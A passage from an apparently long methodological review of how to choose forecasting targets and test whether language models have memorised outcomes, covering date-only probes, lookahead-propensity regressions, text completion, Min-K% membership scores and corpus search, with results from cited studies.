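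The size of the errors suggests that GPT-4o did not calculate the returns from the month-end levels it remembered. If each level were off by 0.6 per cent, the calculated returns would be off by at most about 1.2 points on average, but GPT-4o's returns were off by 3.36. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had asked it only for an answer and a confidence level. A model that writes out its calculations first could combine the levels it remembers, so a calculated target that one model cannot work out from memory may be recoverable by another that reasons at greater length.

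### Changes, ranks and residuals

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about comparisons. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, they argue that models often learn individual facts without memorising how those facts compare, and they propose training forecasters on such comparisons for events before the cutoff. They suggest, for example, comparing the success of products launched at the same time or the later citation counts of conference papers.

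Lee and colleagues' main evidence comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025). In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, they gave models pairs of AI research ideas and asked which had performed better on a set of tests. Models without special training were right about half the time, even though, according to Lee and colleagues, the models knew about the individual papers. But every test pair included at least one idea published after the models' training cutoff, so the models could not have recalled the comparisons. The result shows that they predicted these comparisons poorly, but it does not show that models fail to remember comparisons in general.

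How much protection a change or a comparison gives depends on how well the model recalls its parts. GPT-4o's remembered daily levels for the Nasdaq were off by 1.8 per cent on average, about three times as much as for the S&P 500, and it got the direction of the daily move right on 69 per cent of days for the Nasdaq, compared with 81 per cent for the S&P 500. Such a target should therefore give more protection when the errors in the remembered parts are large relative to the difference the evaluator asks about. Errors in the same direction protect less, because they can cancel out. GPT-4o's remembered prices for Apple were mostly far too low, yet it still got the direction right in 73 per cent of months.

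A published ranking offers no such protection. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also has models predict which of two research ideas did better, and it takes the outcomes from public leaderboards. These list methods with their scores, so a model trained on a copy of the leaderboard has been trained on the answer.

Official data series can supply changes in almost unlimited numbers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives the general form of such questions as

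*P*(*Y*(*r*) > *v* | data up to *f*),

the probability that a series *Y* will exceed a reference value *v* on the resolution date *r*, given what was known on the forecast date *f*. The benchmark ForecastBench generates questions like this automatically, and *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes two good examples from December 2024. One asks whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport in France will be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. Hardly anyone will ever write about that, and the weather station settles the answer.

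The other question is whether the 90-day average of an American overnight interest rate will rise over the same week. The answer is easy to score and would be hard to remember, since few articles would mention it. But anyone could work it out, so the question tests arithmetic rather than foresight. The Federal Reserve had cut rates in September and November, so days from before the cuts were dropping out of the average and days with lower rates were replacing them. The average was practically certain to fall.

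Changing the form of the answer does not stop a model from using a value it has memorised. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) had models forecast an index of online job adverts in 55 sectors, either by predicting the next value directly or by predicting a multiplier *m* to apply to the previous value. The multiplier may encourage smoother forecasts, but a model that has memorised the next value can divide it by the previous one to get *m*. The study also split each series into earlier years for input and later years for testing. This keeps the later values out of the prompt, but the model may still have seen them in training unless its training cutoff comes before the test years.

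A residual, which is what remains of an outcome after subtracting some expected value, looks harder to memorise. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, score forecasts of American economic statistics partly through the surprise in each release,

*S* = (*X* − *Xᶜ*)/*σ*,

where *X* is the published figure, *Xᶜ* is economists' consensus forecast and *σ* is the usual size of surprises in that series. They use it only on live forecasts, because they consider past headline figures too widely reported for a fair test. Using surprises in a backtest would not solve the problem, since financial reporters lead with them. A headline quoted by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, says that a bank earned $0.94 a share and missed an estimate of $0.97, so it states the outcome, the expected value and the direction of the residual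 together. Subtracting the median of twenty similar firms that the evaluator has picked would be safer, because nobody publishes that number.

### Conjunctions of events

An evaluator can also ask whether several events all happened. Fewer people will have written about the combination than about each event, but a model that has memorised the events can combine them. For example, ForecastBench includes the question "Will four SpaceX Starship launches successfully reach outer space in 2024?" News organisations covered every launch, so a model with a later training cutoff could count the successful ones. Its answer would also depend on the meaning of "successfully", and people argue about such words when a question resolves.

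Conjunctions are especially weak when the answer is no, because remembering a single event that failed to happen is enough to answer correctly. They also quickly become lopsided, so the test loses most of its power while leakage falls only a little. If three independent events each have even odds, all three happen only one time in eight, and a model that always says no is right 87.5 per cent of the time. A model that has a 90 per cent chance of remembering each event still remembers all three 73 per cent of the time.

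### Little-known entities

The simplest way to find outcomes that training text rarely states is to ask about places, companies or people that few have written about, but the model may then give the same answer every time. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Meta's Llama to predict whether violence would escalate in conflict zones with different amounts of media coverage. Llama predicted escalation every time for the thinly covered zones. Its score on those cases measures how often violence escalated, not its ability to tell one case from another.

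Familiar places did not guarantee good forecasts either. In 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, GPT-4o never predicted an escalation and so missed all five, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical baseline given no country names predicted all five. It also raised false alarms (about 17, calculated from its reported score), but its predictions did respond to the evidence.

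The study compares places that differ in many ways besides coverage, so it cannot show that obscurity caused Llama's behaviour. It does show why an evaluator needs a simple baseline. If the baseline can predict the outcomes and the language model cannot, the target contains a signal that the model is missing. If both fail, the target may be too noisy to be a useful test. Larger models also recall rarer facts, so an entity that is obscure enough for today's models may not be obscure enough for later ones.

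### When has a model "seen" a test item?

Ludwig and colleagues state formally what an evaluator needs to assume about the training data. Let *r* be a piece of text from which the model predicts an outcome *Yᵣ*, such as the description of a bill in Congress and whether the bill passed. Let *m*(*r*) be the model's prediction and *ℓ* a measure of its error. *Dᵣ* is 1 if the researcher's sample includes the text and 0 otherwise, and *tᵣ* is 1 if the training data include it and 0 otherwise. Write *q*(*tᵣ*) for the probability of that training status, and *q*(*tᵣ* | *Dᵣ* = 1) for the same probability once we know that the researcher sampled the text. There is no training leakage if

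E[ Σᵣ *Dᵣ* × ( *q*(*tᵣ* | *Dᵣ* = 1) / *q*(*tᵣ*) − 1 ) × *ℓ*(*Yᵣ*, *m*(*r*)) ] = 0,

where E is the average over the samples the researcher might have drawn.

In words, learning that the researcher picked a text should not change the chance that the model trained on it, or at least any change should be unrelated to how well the model predicts. Suppose a typical bill has a 50 per cent chance of being in the training data, but a bill in the researcher's convenient online database has a 90 per cent chance. For a bill in the training data, the ratio is 1.8 and the bracket is 0.8. If the model also does better on such bills, the researcher will overestimate how well it predicts bills in general.

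Ludwig and colleagues suggest several ways to meet the condition. A researcher can use a model with fixed, published parameters and test it only on documents written after its release. Confidential documents also qualify if they never became public, because their chance of being in the training data is zero whether or not the researcher picks them. A random sample from a known collection, such as all economics papers from 2000 to 2020, meets the condition too, because the selection doesn't depend on which papers a developer trained on.

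The condition is narrow, because random sampling meets it even if the model has read every paper in the collection and memorised how often each is cited. The average score then correctly measures how well the model does on those papers, memory included, but not how well it would predict citations for next year's papers, which is what a forecaster would want to know.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that the condition covers only the input text. Later text can change how a model interprets an input it has never seen, and Zhang and Stadie's "bridge data" can include the outcome without containing the question. For example, a confidential case note about whether to release a defendant before trial satisfies the condition, but a local newspaper may have reported the release. Evaluators therefore need to check where both the input and the outcome have appeared.

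Ludwig and colleagues' test on Congress provides strong evidence that GPT-4o had read bill descriptions, but no reason to think it remembered the votes. Given the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions, GPT-4o completed 344 word for word, so it had almost certainly read them. It also predicted correctly whether a bill would pass the House 91.2 per cent of the time, and the Senate 92.5 per cent, which they attribute to leakage. But only 7.4 per cent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 per cent the Senate, so always answering no would have been right 92.6 and 94.0 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o.

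### Records that nobody has published

Private records offer the most direct protection, since a model cannot have been trained on data that never left an organisation's computers. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used predictions from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to make the estimates from three trials more precise. One trial's data were private, so the researchers could rule out leakage without further tests.

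For a trial with public data, the researchers had to argue indirectly that the model had not used remembered outcomes. They reasoned that memory would help most with predictions about citations, yet ten measures based on the model's judgement of quality all worked better. This is encouraging, but the model might also have absorbed a paper's reputation from later text and expressed it as a judgement of quality. In the remaining trial, the predictions did not improve precision, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had not used the outcomes. That inference is only moderately strong, because false or vague memories can also fail to improve precision.

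Wen and colleagues tested their research forecaster on 35 projects that had never appeared on the internet. The forecaster was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and connected to a paper search tool. It was right 77 per cent of the time on 1,585 published test pairs but 63.6 per cent of the time on the unpublished projects. Part of the gap may arise because researchers usually publish a new method when it beats older ones, which makes published comparisons easier to guess. However, they found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. The unpublished projects also differ in subject and style, and there are too few of them to show clearly that the forecaster did better than guessing.

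Small samples are typical of private records, and outsiders cannot check the scoring. Everything also depends on the claim that the records stayed private.

### Experiments that nobody has published yet

Pre-registered experiments come close to meeting all five requirements. Researchers file a public plan of what they will measure, which gives the forecaster real evidence. The results do not exist in any text until the researchers release them, and the released results settle the question.

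Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to predict the results of such experiments from their plans. The study used only experiments whose results first became public in 2026, and tested each model on results released after its training cutoff. Vivalt searched for earlier releases and excluded experiments whose findings had already appeared elsewhere. The models could also flag any result they recalled. They flagged none among the 39 remaining papers but some among the excluded ones, which suggests that the search for earlier releases was useful.

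One model wrote the questions and another reviewed them, and neither saw the results. This avoided questions that only someone who knew the outcome would ask, but it made scoring difficult. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, and Vivalt could match only 5,307 of them to a published result. Vivalt then removed questions that could not be put on a common scale, questions where the result answered a materially different question, and a few other groups, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. About 90 per cent of the original questions were dropped, and which ones remained depended partly on which results researchers chose to report.

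On 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on the normal spread of each outcome. Most effects in such experiments are small, which makes a low error easier to achieve than it sounds, so a comparison with simple guesses is more informative. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, nearly 50 per cent lower than the 0.040 from always predicting no effect and about 39 per cent lower than the 0.035 from predicting the average effect in the other papers. This is good evidence of real forecasting ability, although 21 papers is a small sample and a few of them account for much of the error.

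Evaluators can also create the outcomes themselves. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) built 288 machine-learning experiments and compared the measured scores with the predictions of five leading models. With this approach, evaluators don't have to wait for other people to publish, but every target may require an expensive training run. Many ideas also fail to improve on the starting point, so a model can do fairly well by always predicting no improvement.

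### Questions rewritten from a source

When private data or fresh experiments are unavailable, researchers often turn a news report into a question that someone could supposedly have asked before the event. The question's wording does not appear in the training text, but the report or another account of the event might appear there.

The choice of event can give the answer away even to a model that has read nothing about it. News organisations mostly cover things that happened, so questions based on their reports tend to have the answer yes. Paleka and colleagues found that weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset by looking for shortcuts in the questions. Its creators had tried to balance the answers by changing details to make similar questions with the opposite outcome. But many questions were still oddly specific. One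 asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask without having seen the report. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of the dataset has this problem, though they admit that the judgement is subjective.

Events that produce no news are missing from such datasets. In 2024, someone might reasonably have asked a forecaster to predict a company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the correct answer is zero, but few reporters will write about its third quarter, so the question will probably never be generated.

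A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the date of the test, even if people asked the question in advance. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model tested in 2025 can deduce from the date that the answer is no. They found that at least 3.8 per cent of one published dataset and 10 per cent of another allowed this kind of deduction. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

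### A procedure for screening targets

The failures above suggest the following order of work. The early steps need no model, so an evaluator can discard bad candidates cheaply.

1. **Write the definition in full.** State the unit, the source, the dates and the formula. Zhao and colleagues also specify whether an inflation figure includes all prices or only "core" ones, and whether growth is monthly or yearly. For statistics that are later revised, say which release counts.
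2. **Check that every answer was possible to confirm.** Drop any question that could have resolved only one way by the time of the test.
3. **Look for the answer in the inputs.** Remove anything that equals the target or determines it, as Bitcoin's adjusted closing price did.
4. **List the facts that would let someone calculate the outcome.** Search for them in tables as well as prose. Gorla and Puduppully recommend treating share prices and other widely copied data as contaminated unless there is evidence to the contrary.
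5. **Consider what hindsight alone would reveal.** If a person who knew only the major events of the period could beat a guess, choose another period or subtract the average of a peer group.
6. **Trace the first release of the outcome.** Include drafts, talks and press reports, and do this for the outcome even if the input is private.
7. **Test whether the model recalls the target or its parts.** The tests themselves need some care. A correct answer shows that the model knows the outcome, but a failure is weaker evidence, because another prompt might succeed.
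8. **Find out whether recall affects the forecast.** *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* separates how strongly a model has memorised each outcome from its general tendency to use such memories, and contamination requires both. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds an investment portfolio entirely from what the model remembers about currency returns, then uses it as a benchmark for the portfolio based on the model's forecasts.
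9. **Confirm that the target is predictable.** A simple method that uses only earlier data should do better than a constant guess. If none does, there needs to be some other reason to expect a signal.
10. **Choose a score that memory would change.** Compare the model with naive forecasts such as "same as yesterday" or "always no", and report direction as well as the size of the error.

### What these targets cost

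Subtracting one quantity from another usually makes a target noisier. If two numbers have independent errors of equal variance, the error in their difference has twice that variance. Subtraction also removes whatever the two have in common, which may be the part that evidence could predict. A forecaster who correctly expects all bank shares to fall gets no credit when the target is one bank's performance relative to the others.

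Detecting a weak signal then requires a large sample. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 independent questions to distinguish a model that is right 60 per cent of the time from a coin toss, and about 2,200 if the model is right 53 per cent of the time. Data series can supply that many, but Lee and colleagues warn that economic indicators tend to rise and fall together. A thousand questions from one boom may contain no more information than a few dozen independent ones.

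Skill at forecasting an obscure target may also carry over poorly to the subject an evaluator cares about. Forecasting temperatures at a French airport is mostly a statistical exercise. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* submitted a statistical method's estimate directly because its language model struggled with the raw weather data. A good score on those questions is therefore not evidence that the language model could forecast a recession. Lee and colleagues likewise consider it an open question whether training on poorly remembered events improves forecasting in general.

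Finally, once a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they can enter the next model's training data. Running the test can have the same effect if a company trains on what its users submit, and Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers may have leaked 263 benchmarks to OpenAI this way. Keeping the questions secret slows the leakage but prevents others from checking the scoring. For data series, a reasonable compromise is to publish the rule that generates the questions, along with the old questions and answers, and apply the rule to new dates for each new model.

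## Testing whether a model already knows the target

A model may have memorised the outcome even if the evaluator chose the target carefully. Researchers use five main kinds of test for this. Some check for the outcome itself and others only for related text, so the meaning of a positive result depends on the test.

| Test | What the evaluator supplies | What comes back | What a positive result shows |
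|---|---|---|---|
| Date-only probe | A variable and a date | An answer, or a probability for each answer | The model has stored information about the outcome |
| Recall regression | Recall answers, forecasts and true outcomes | A coefficient | Forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger |
| Text completion | The first half of a text | A second half | The model probably trained on that text or a copy |
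| Membership score | A whole text | A measure of how predictable the model finds it | Often only that the text is of a familiar kind |
| Corpus search | A phrase and a searchable training corpus | The number of copies | The training text contains the phrase |

### Asking about the outcome with only a date

Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a date-only probe, asking GPT-4o for past unemployment rates without giving it any evidence. A correct answer is unlikely to be a lucky guess when it is an exact figure, but it could easily be one when there are only two possible answers.

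Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether the first official estimate of American GDP growth was above or below an annual rate of 2 per cent in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. They scored each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the two words:

score = log *P*(above) − log *P*(below).

They evaluated the scores using the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen quarter with growth above 2 per cent higher than a randomly chosen quarter with growth below it. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

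The researchers tested whether a model that has never read the outcomes scores about 0.5. They put the same questions to ChronoGPT, a family of small date-limited models, meaning models trained only on text from before a fixed date. The family has one version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. In one test they switched versions every year, so that the training text always ended before the outcome came out. In others they used a single version throughout.

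| Model | AUC, 2000–2024 | AUC, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, new version each year | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ChronoGPT, text to 2011 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ChronoGPT, text to 2024 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 0.75 | 0.68 |
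| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models without knowledge of the outcomes can reach an AUC of about 0.64, so chance is the wrong baseline. That figure is slightly too high, because it comes from the ChronoGPT version trained on text to 2011, which could have covered nearly half of the outcomes. On the outcomes from 2012 to 2024, which its training text could not have covered, it scored 0.60. Another version, trained on text to 2019, scored 0.70 on the 21 quarters its text could not have covered. That sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, but a score in the 0.60s clearly does not prove that a model has memorised the outcomes.

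A model can score above 0.5 without any memory of the outcomes if its leanings happen to match their pattern. A model that leans towards "below" whenever the prompt contains "first quarter" will look well informed in a period when first quarters were often weak. Three ChronoGPT versions scored between 0.70 and 0.73 when quarters were compared only within the same year. Subtracting each version's average answer for the words "first" to "fourth" lowered the scores to between 0.52 and 0.61. Such leanings can also lower a score. A version of DatedGPT, another date-limited family, scored only 0.36 over the whole period.

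Six of the seven modern models beat the yearly ChronoGPT, even after correcting for seven comparisons. The exception was the smallest, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The yearly ChronoGPT may be too easy to beat, because its scores come from many versions, and mixing them distorts the ranking if some versions lean towards "above" more than others. A fairer comparison uses only the version trained on text to 2011, tested on the quarters from 2012 onwards. The same six models still beat it, by 0.08 to 0.17, although 52 quarters are too few to measure the gap precisely.

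The models seem to have memorised which years were good or bad, rather than individual quarters. When the researchers compared quarters within the same year and removed the effect of the quarter words, the modern models scored only 0.53 to 0.62, and none of these results was statistically significant. Few years contain both good and bad quarters, so this test had little data. It is also unclear whether the modern models have memorised more than the ChronoGPT version trained on text to 2024, which could have included all but one of the outcomes. Four of the seven scored significantly higher than that version before correction for multiple comparisons, but none did after it.

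In a second probe, Arunkumar and colleagues told each model that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had changed its interest rate on a given date, and asked whether it had raised or lowered it. The modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95, but these scores are not good evidence of memory, because two models scored in the same range on changes they could not have known about. DatedGPT scored 0.79 on 31 such changes, and the ChronoGPT version with text to 2011 scored 0.65 on the changes after its cutoff. The researchers don't know what these two models were relying on, and they draw no conclusion from the probe.

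A high score could be luck, because rate changes come in long runs. The 31 changes after 2011 were nine rises, then five cuts, eleven rises and six cuts. A model that leans vaguely towards one answer in certain years needs to be lucky only about four times, once per run, to score highly. The best modern model, at 0.95, may well remember the decisions, but this probe cannot prove it.

### Testing whether recall reaches the forecast

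A model might have memorised an outcome without using it in a forecast. Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan designed a test for this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They used Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and a training cutoff in December 2023.

They first collected forecasts in the usual way, giving the model 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023 and asking whether each was good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. They coded the answers as 1, 0 and −1.

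In a separate prompt they gave only the company's name, its stock-market symbol and the date of the next trading day. They asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. The lookahead propensity, or LAP, is the total probability of the two definite answers:

*LAP* = *P*(up) + *P*(down).

The probability of "up" alone was about 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares soared after the announcement of a government loan. The average LAP for 2012 to 2023 was 0.41, with many values close to 0 or 1. In 2024, after the training cutoff, every value was below 0.0001.

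Next they checked whether the recall answers contained real information by testing whether *P*(up) − *P*(down) predicted the actual return. A fully confident "up" was associated with a return 0.26 percentage points higher than an "unknown". The effect came entirely from the half of the sample with the higher LAP.

The main step is a regression that asks whether forecasts are more accurate where LAP is high. Write *Y* for the next day's return and *F* for the forecast from the headline:

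*Y* = *β*₁*F* + *β*₂*LAP* + *β*₃(*F* × *LAP*) + company effect + date effect + error.

A positive *β*₃ indicates contamination. To see why, split the outcome into a part *μ* that the headline predicts and a surprise *ε*, so that *Y* = *μ* + *ε*. Suppose a contaminated forecast is

*F* = *μ* + *γLε*,

where *L* is how strongly the model has memorised the outcome, for which LAP serves as the measure, and *γ* is how much of that memory enters the forecast. If *γ* is zero, the forecast is equally good at every level of LAP, and *β*₃ is zero. If *γ* is positive, the forecasts with high LAP contain part of the surprise, so they track the outcome more closely.

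The estimate of *β*₃ was 0.162, with a *t*-statistic of 3.64 (values above about 2 are conventionally significant). A one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, went with a return 0.14 points higher when LAP was zero and 0.30 points higher when LAP was one. The result hardly changed when Gao, Jiang and Yan controlled for the model's confidence in its reading of the headline, so LAP is not just another measure of confidence.

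They found a weaker effect when the model predicted companies' capital spending two quarters ahead from 106,994 earnings-call transcripts. *β*₃ was 0.512 and only just significant, with a *t*-statistic of 2.01. The model's output rarely indicated recall of capital spending, and the average LAP was 0.03.

These results are good evidence that some memory reached the forecasts, but there are other possible explanations. One problem is that LAP measures the model's willingness to commit to an answer, whether or not the answer is right. About half of the daily returns in the headline sample were more than 1 percentage point from zero, so perfect recall of the direction would have produced an effect well above 0.5 points in the validation step. The actual effect was 0.31 points even on the high-LAP half, so many of the confident answers must have been false memories or guesses.

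Another problem is that LAP is highest in turbulent times. Its average reached 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile. If good news moves prices further in a turbulent year, a forecast of "good" will coincide with larger returns when LAP is high, even without leakage. The date effects don't remove this, because they adjust for the average return on a day, not for how strongly shares responded to news.

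The test can also miss heavy contamination. Let *R* be the variance of the surprise divided by the variance of the predictable part. Under the paper's assumptions, the slope linking outcomes to forecasts is

slope = (1 + *RγL*) / (1 + *R*(*γL*)²).

Suppose headlines can predict only 1 per cent of the variation in returns, so that *R* = 99. The slope is 1 with no contamination, rises to 5.5 when *γL* is about 0.09, falls to 2 when *γL* is 0.5, and returns to 1 when the forecast equals the outcome. If many forecasts lie on the falling part of this curve, *β*₃ may be near zero or negative even though the leakage is severe. Gao, Jiang and Yan assume that the slope does not fall, and recommend checking this by estimating the slope separately for different levels of LAP. An evaluator should do this before treating a *β*₃ near zero as reassuring.

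Their last step repeats the test on headlines from after the training cutoff, when contamination should vanish. With the 2024 headlines, *β*₃ was no longer significant (*t* = 1.06). But LAP hardly varied in 2024, so the test had almost no chance of detecting an interaction, whatever had caused the earlier one. A more informative check would give each company its average LAP from before 2024 and test whether, in 2024, headlines about high-scoring companies still predicted returns better than headlines about low-scoring ones. If they did, the earlier result would probably reflect how prominent the companies were.

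For the earnings calls, tiny differences remained in the recall answers after the cutoff, and they still predicted capital spending (*t* = 2.98), though the model could not have memorised it. There were too few quarters to compare each company with its own past, so the researchers compared companies within broad industries. The model may simply have leaned towards "up" for the kinds of company that invest heavily, and such a leaning can look like memory, as with the interest-rate probe.

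### Recall tests without access to probabilities

Users cannot see the probabilities of many commercial models. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, instead asked each model every recall question 20 times and used the share of definite answers as its LAP. The study tested 15 models from seven companies on monthly outcomes in financial markets.

Some small models guess when they should answer "unknown", so their LAP stays high even after the training cutoff, as if they had seen later outcomes too. Jia therefore checked how often the recalled direction was right. Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were right 43, 48 and 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The 70-billion-parameter version was right 68 per cent of the time. That figure needs a stricter baseline than chance, because a model that always answers "up" will be right more than half the time if the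 market usually rises.

The regression is also unreliable when LAP barely varies. In a related regression, one model produced an absurd coefficient of 12.5, so Jia now leaves the result undefined if the variance of LAP is 0.0001 or less. Under that rule, the 2024 headline test of Gao, Jiang and Yan would have no result, because its LAP variance was about 0.00000000003.

Small technical choices can also change the measurements. For one Gemini model, the parsing program rejected a quarter of the answers because of their formatting. Accepting them raised the model's average LAP before the cutoff from 0.34 to 0.43. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved the estimated end of one model's knowledge by four months.

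Recall does not always affect a model's behaviour. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced claims of recall for outcomes up to about their cutoffs but not for later ones, as expected if the memories were real. Yet adding the date to a prompt full of economic data had no detectable effect on their market predictions. A positive date-only probe is therefore a reason to suspect a forecast, but more evidence is needed to show that memory affected it.

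### Asking the model to finish a text

In a completion test, the evaluator gives the model the first half of a document and compares its continuation with the real second half. A long exact match is unlikely unless the model trained on the document or a copy of it.

Ludwig and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o, which completed 344 of 10,000 bill descriptions and 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 word for word. These are minimum figures for exposure, because a developer who trained on part of a public database probably trained on much more of it, and a model can benefit from text that it cannot recite.

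Some exact matches are stronger evidence than others. Many bill descriptions end with the stock phrase "and for other purposes", which the model could guess. One headline reports that Sinclair had completed its purchase of regional sports networks from Disney. A model that knew of the deal might produce the same words without having read the headline, especially since the prompt gave the company's name and the date. Another headline ends with an analyst's price target of 62 for the games company Activision Blizzard, a specific number that is much harder to guess.

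Near matches are less convincing than exact ones. Ludwig and colleagues measured how close GPT-4o's bill descriptions were in meaning to the originals, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The descriptions averaged 0.83, compared with 0.38 for two bills picked at random. But GPT-4o was given half of each description, so it knew the bill's subject, while the random pairs had no subject in common. It would be fairer to compare GPT-4o with a date-limited model completing the same descriptions.

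The completions show that GPT-4o had been exposed to the descriptions, but the accuracy of its predictions about the votes does not, since always answering "no" would have been slightly more accurate. Still, GPT-4o predicted success for 19.8 per cent of the bills that passed the House, compared with 3.1 per cent of those that failed, which is about 147 correct predictions of success and 287 false alarms. Roughly a third of the bills it picked passed, more than four times the overall rate of 7.4 per cent.

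This skill could come from memory, particularly as the prompt included each bill's official number. It could also come from the description, since a bill to rename a post office is more likely to succeed than one to rewrite the tax code. Comparing the predictions for the 344 memorised bills with those for similar bills would be more informative.

### Scoring how familiar a text looks

Evaluators use membership scores to try to detect whether a model was trained on a text, without prompting it to recite anything. They run the whole text through the model and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text. Most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict, even if the model has never seen the text. The few surprising ones should be more informative, because training on a text makes even its unusual words more predictable.

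The score called Min-K% therefore averages only the least predictable tokens. For a text with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, let *M* be the *K* per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and |*M*| their number. Then

Min-K% = (1/|*M*|) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁), summing over the tokens in *M*.

A score closer to zero means the text looks more familiar. Suppose a ten-token sentence has two surprising tokens, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. With *K* set to 20, the score is the average of their logarithms, −3.9. If training on the sentence raises the two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the score becomes −1.4. A variant, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score for how predictable the next word was in general at that point.

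Texts also differ in predictability for many reasons besides whether the model trained on them. Arunkumar and colleagues applied the scores to 429 Federal Reserve documents from 2000 to 2026. A date-limited model cannot have trained on documents from after its cutoff, so those should look less familiar. But for the ChronoGPT version trained on text to 2011, the simple average over all tokens had an AUC of 0.16, which means that in a random pair of documents from before and after the cutoff, the later one looked more familiar 84 per cent of the time. Min-K% did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.34, but it still scored the later document as more familiar more often than not.

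The Federal Reserve's language changed over those decades, and the scores reflected that change. Restricting the comparison to documents from within two years of the cutoff did not solve the problem, as the AUC for Min-K% ranged from 0.26 to 0.77 across four versions of ChronoGPT.

Differences between types of document can also distort the results. OLMo-2's training corpus is public, so the researchers could check which documents had text in it. Min-K% at first seemed to identify these documents well, with an AUC of 0.77. But the corpus contained text from nearly all of the central bank's short policy statements and from far fewer of its long minutes, and Min-K% was good at telling statements from minutes. When the researchers compared only documents of the same type from the same year, the AUC fell to 0.54, which was not significantly different from guessing.

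A 2024 study by Duan and colleagues, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, similarly found that such methods barely beat chance on models trained on a known corpus. It traced many of the reported successes to comparisons between texts from different periods. A test on dated outcomes has the same problem when it compares documents from before the cutoff with documents from after it. Membership scores are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a backtest is uncontaminated.

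### Searching the training text itself

If the training corpus is open, an evaluator can search it directly. Arunkumar and colleagues took up to three 14-word phrases from each Federal Reserve document and counted exact copies in the main corpus used to train OLMo-2. They chose only phrases that appeared in no earlier Federal Reserve document, because the bank's statements repeat whole sentences from one meeting to the next and an ordinary phrase might have matched an older statement.

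They found text from 68 per cent of the documents released up to 2021 and from none of those released in 2023 or later. The latest document with a match was the statement of 2 November 2022. OLMo-2's published cutoff is December 2023, so the real cutoff for this kind of text was about a year earlier.

This is unlikely to be an accident of the search. The corpus contained text from 183 of the 189 statements up to 2022, so if coverage had continued at that rate, the search would have found most of the eight statements from 2023. But the result applies only to Federal Reserve documents. News reports or economic data from 2023 may be in the corpus, and the search did not cover the later stages of training, so an evaluator can't conclude that OLMo-2 knows nothing about the economy in 2023.

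A match might come from a newspaper that quoted the statement, in which case the model trained on the quotation but perhaps not on the document. A phrase with no match might still appear in the corpus in slightly different words.

The length of the phrase affects how much a search misses. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared search rules on 13 question sets and seven models in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. They judged each rule by whether models scored higher on the full set than on the questions the rule marked as clean. A higher score on the full set meant that the rule had probably found questions on which the models had an unfair advantage. Rules missed contaminated questions if they required matches longer than eight tokens or ignored phrases that appeared only once in the corpus. Looking at the longest single match also worked better than adding up many small ones,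 because stock phrases produce matches unrelated to the question.

By this standard, a search for 14-word phrases will miss a good deal of contamination. It was still a sensible way to find the last Federal Reserve document in the corpus, because a false match would have given the wrong date. An evaluator who wants to exclude every contaminated target should use shorter phrases and accept more false matches.

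### What a failed test leaves open

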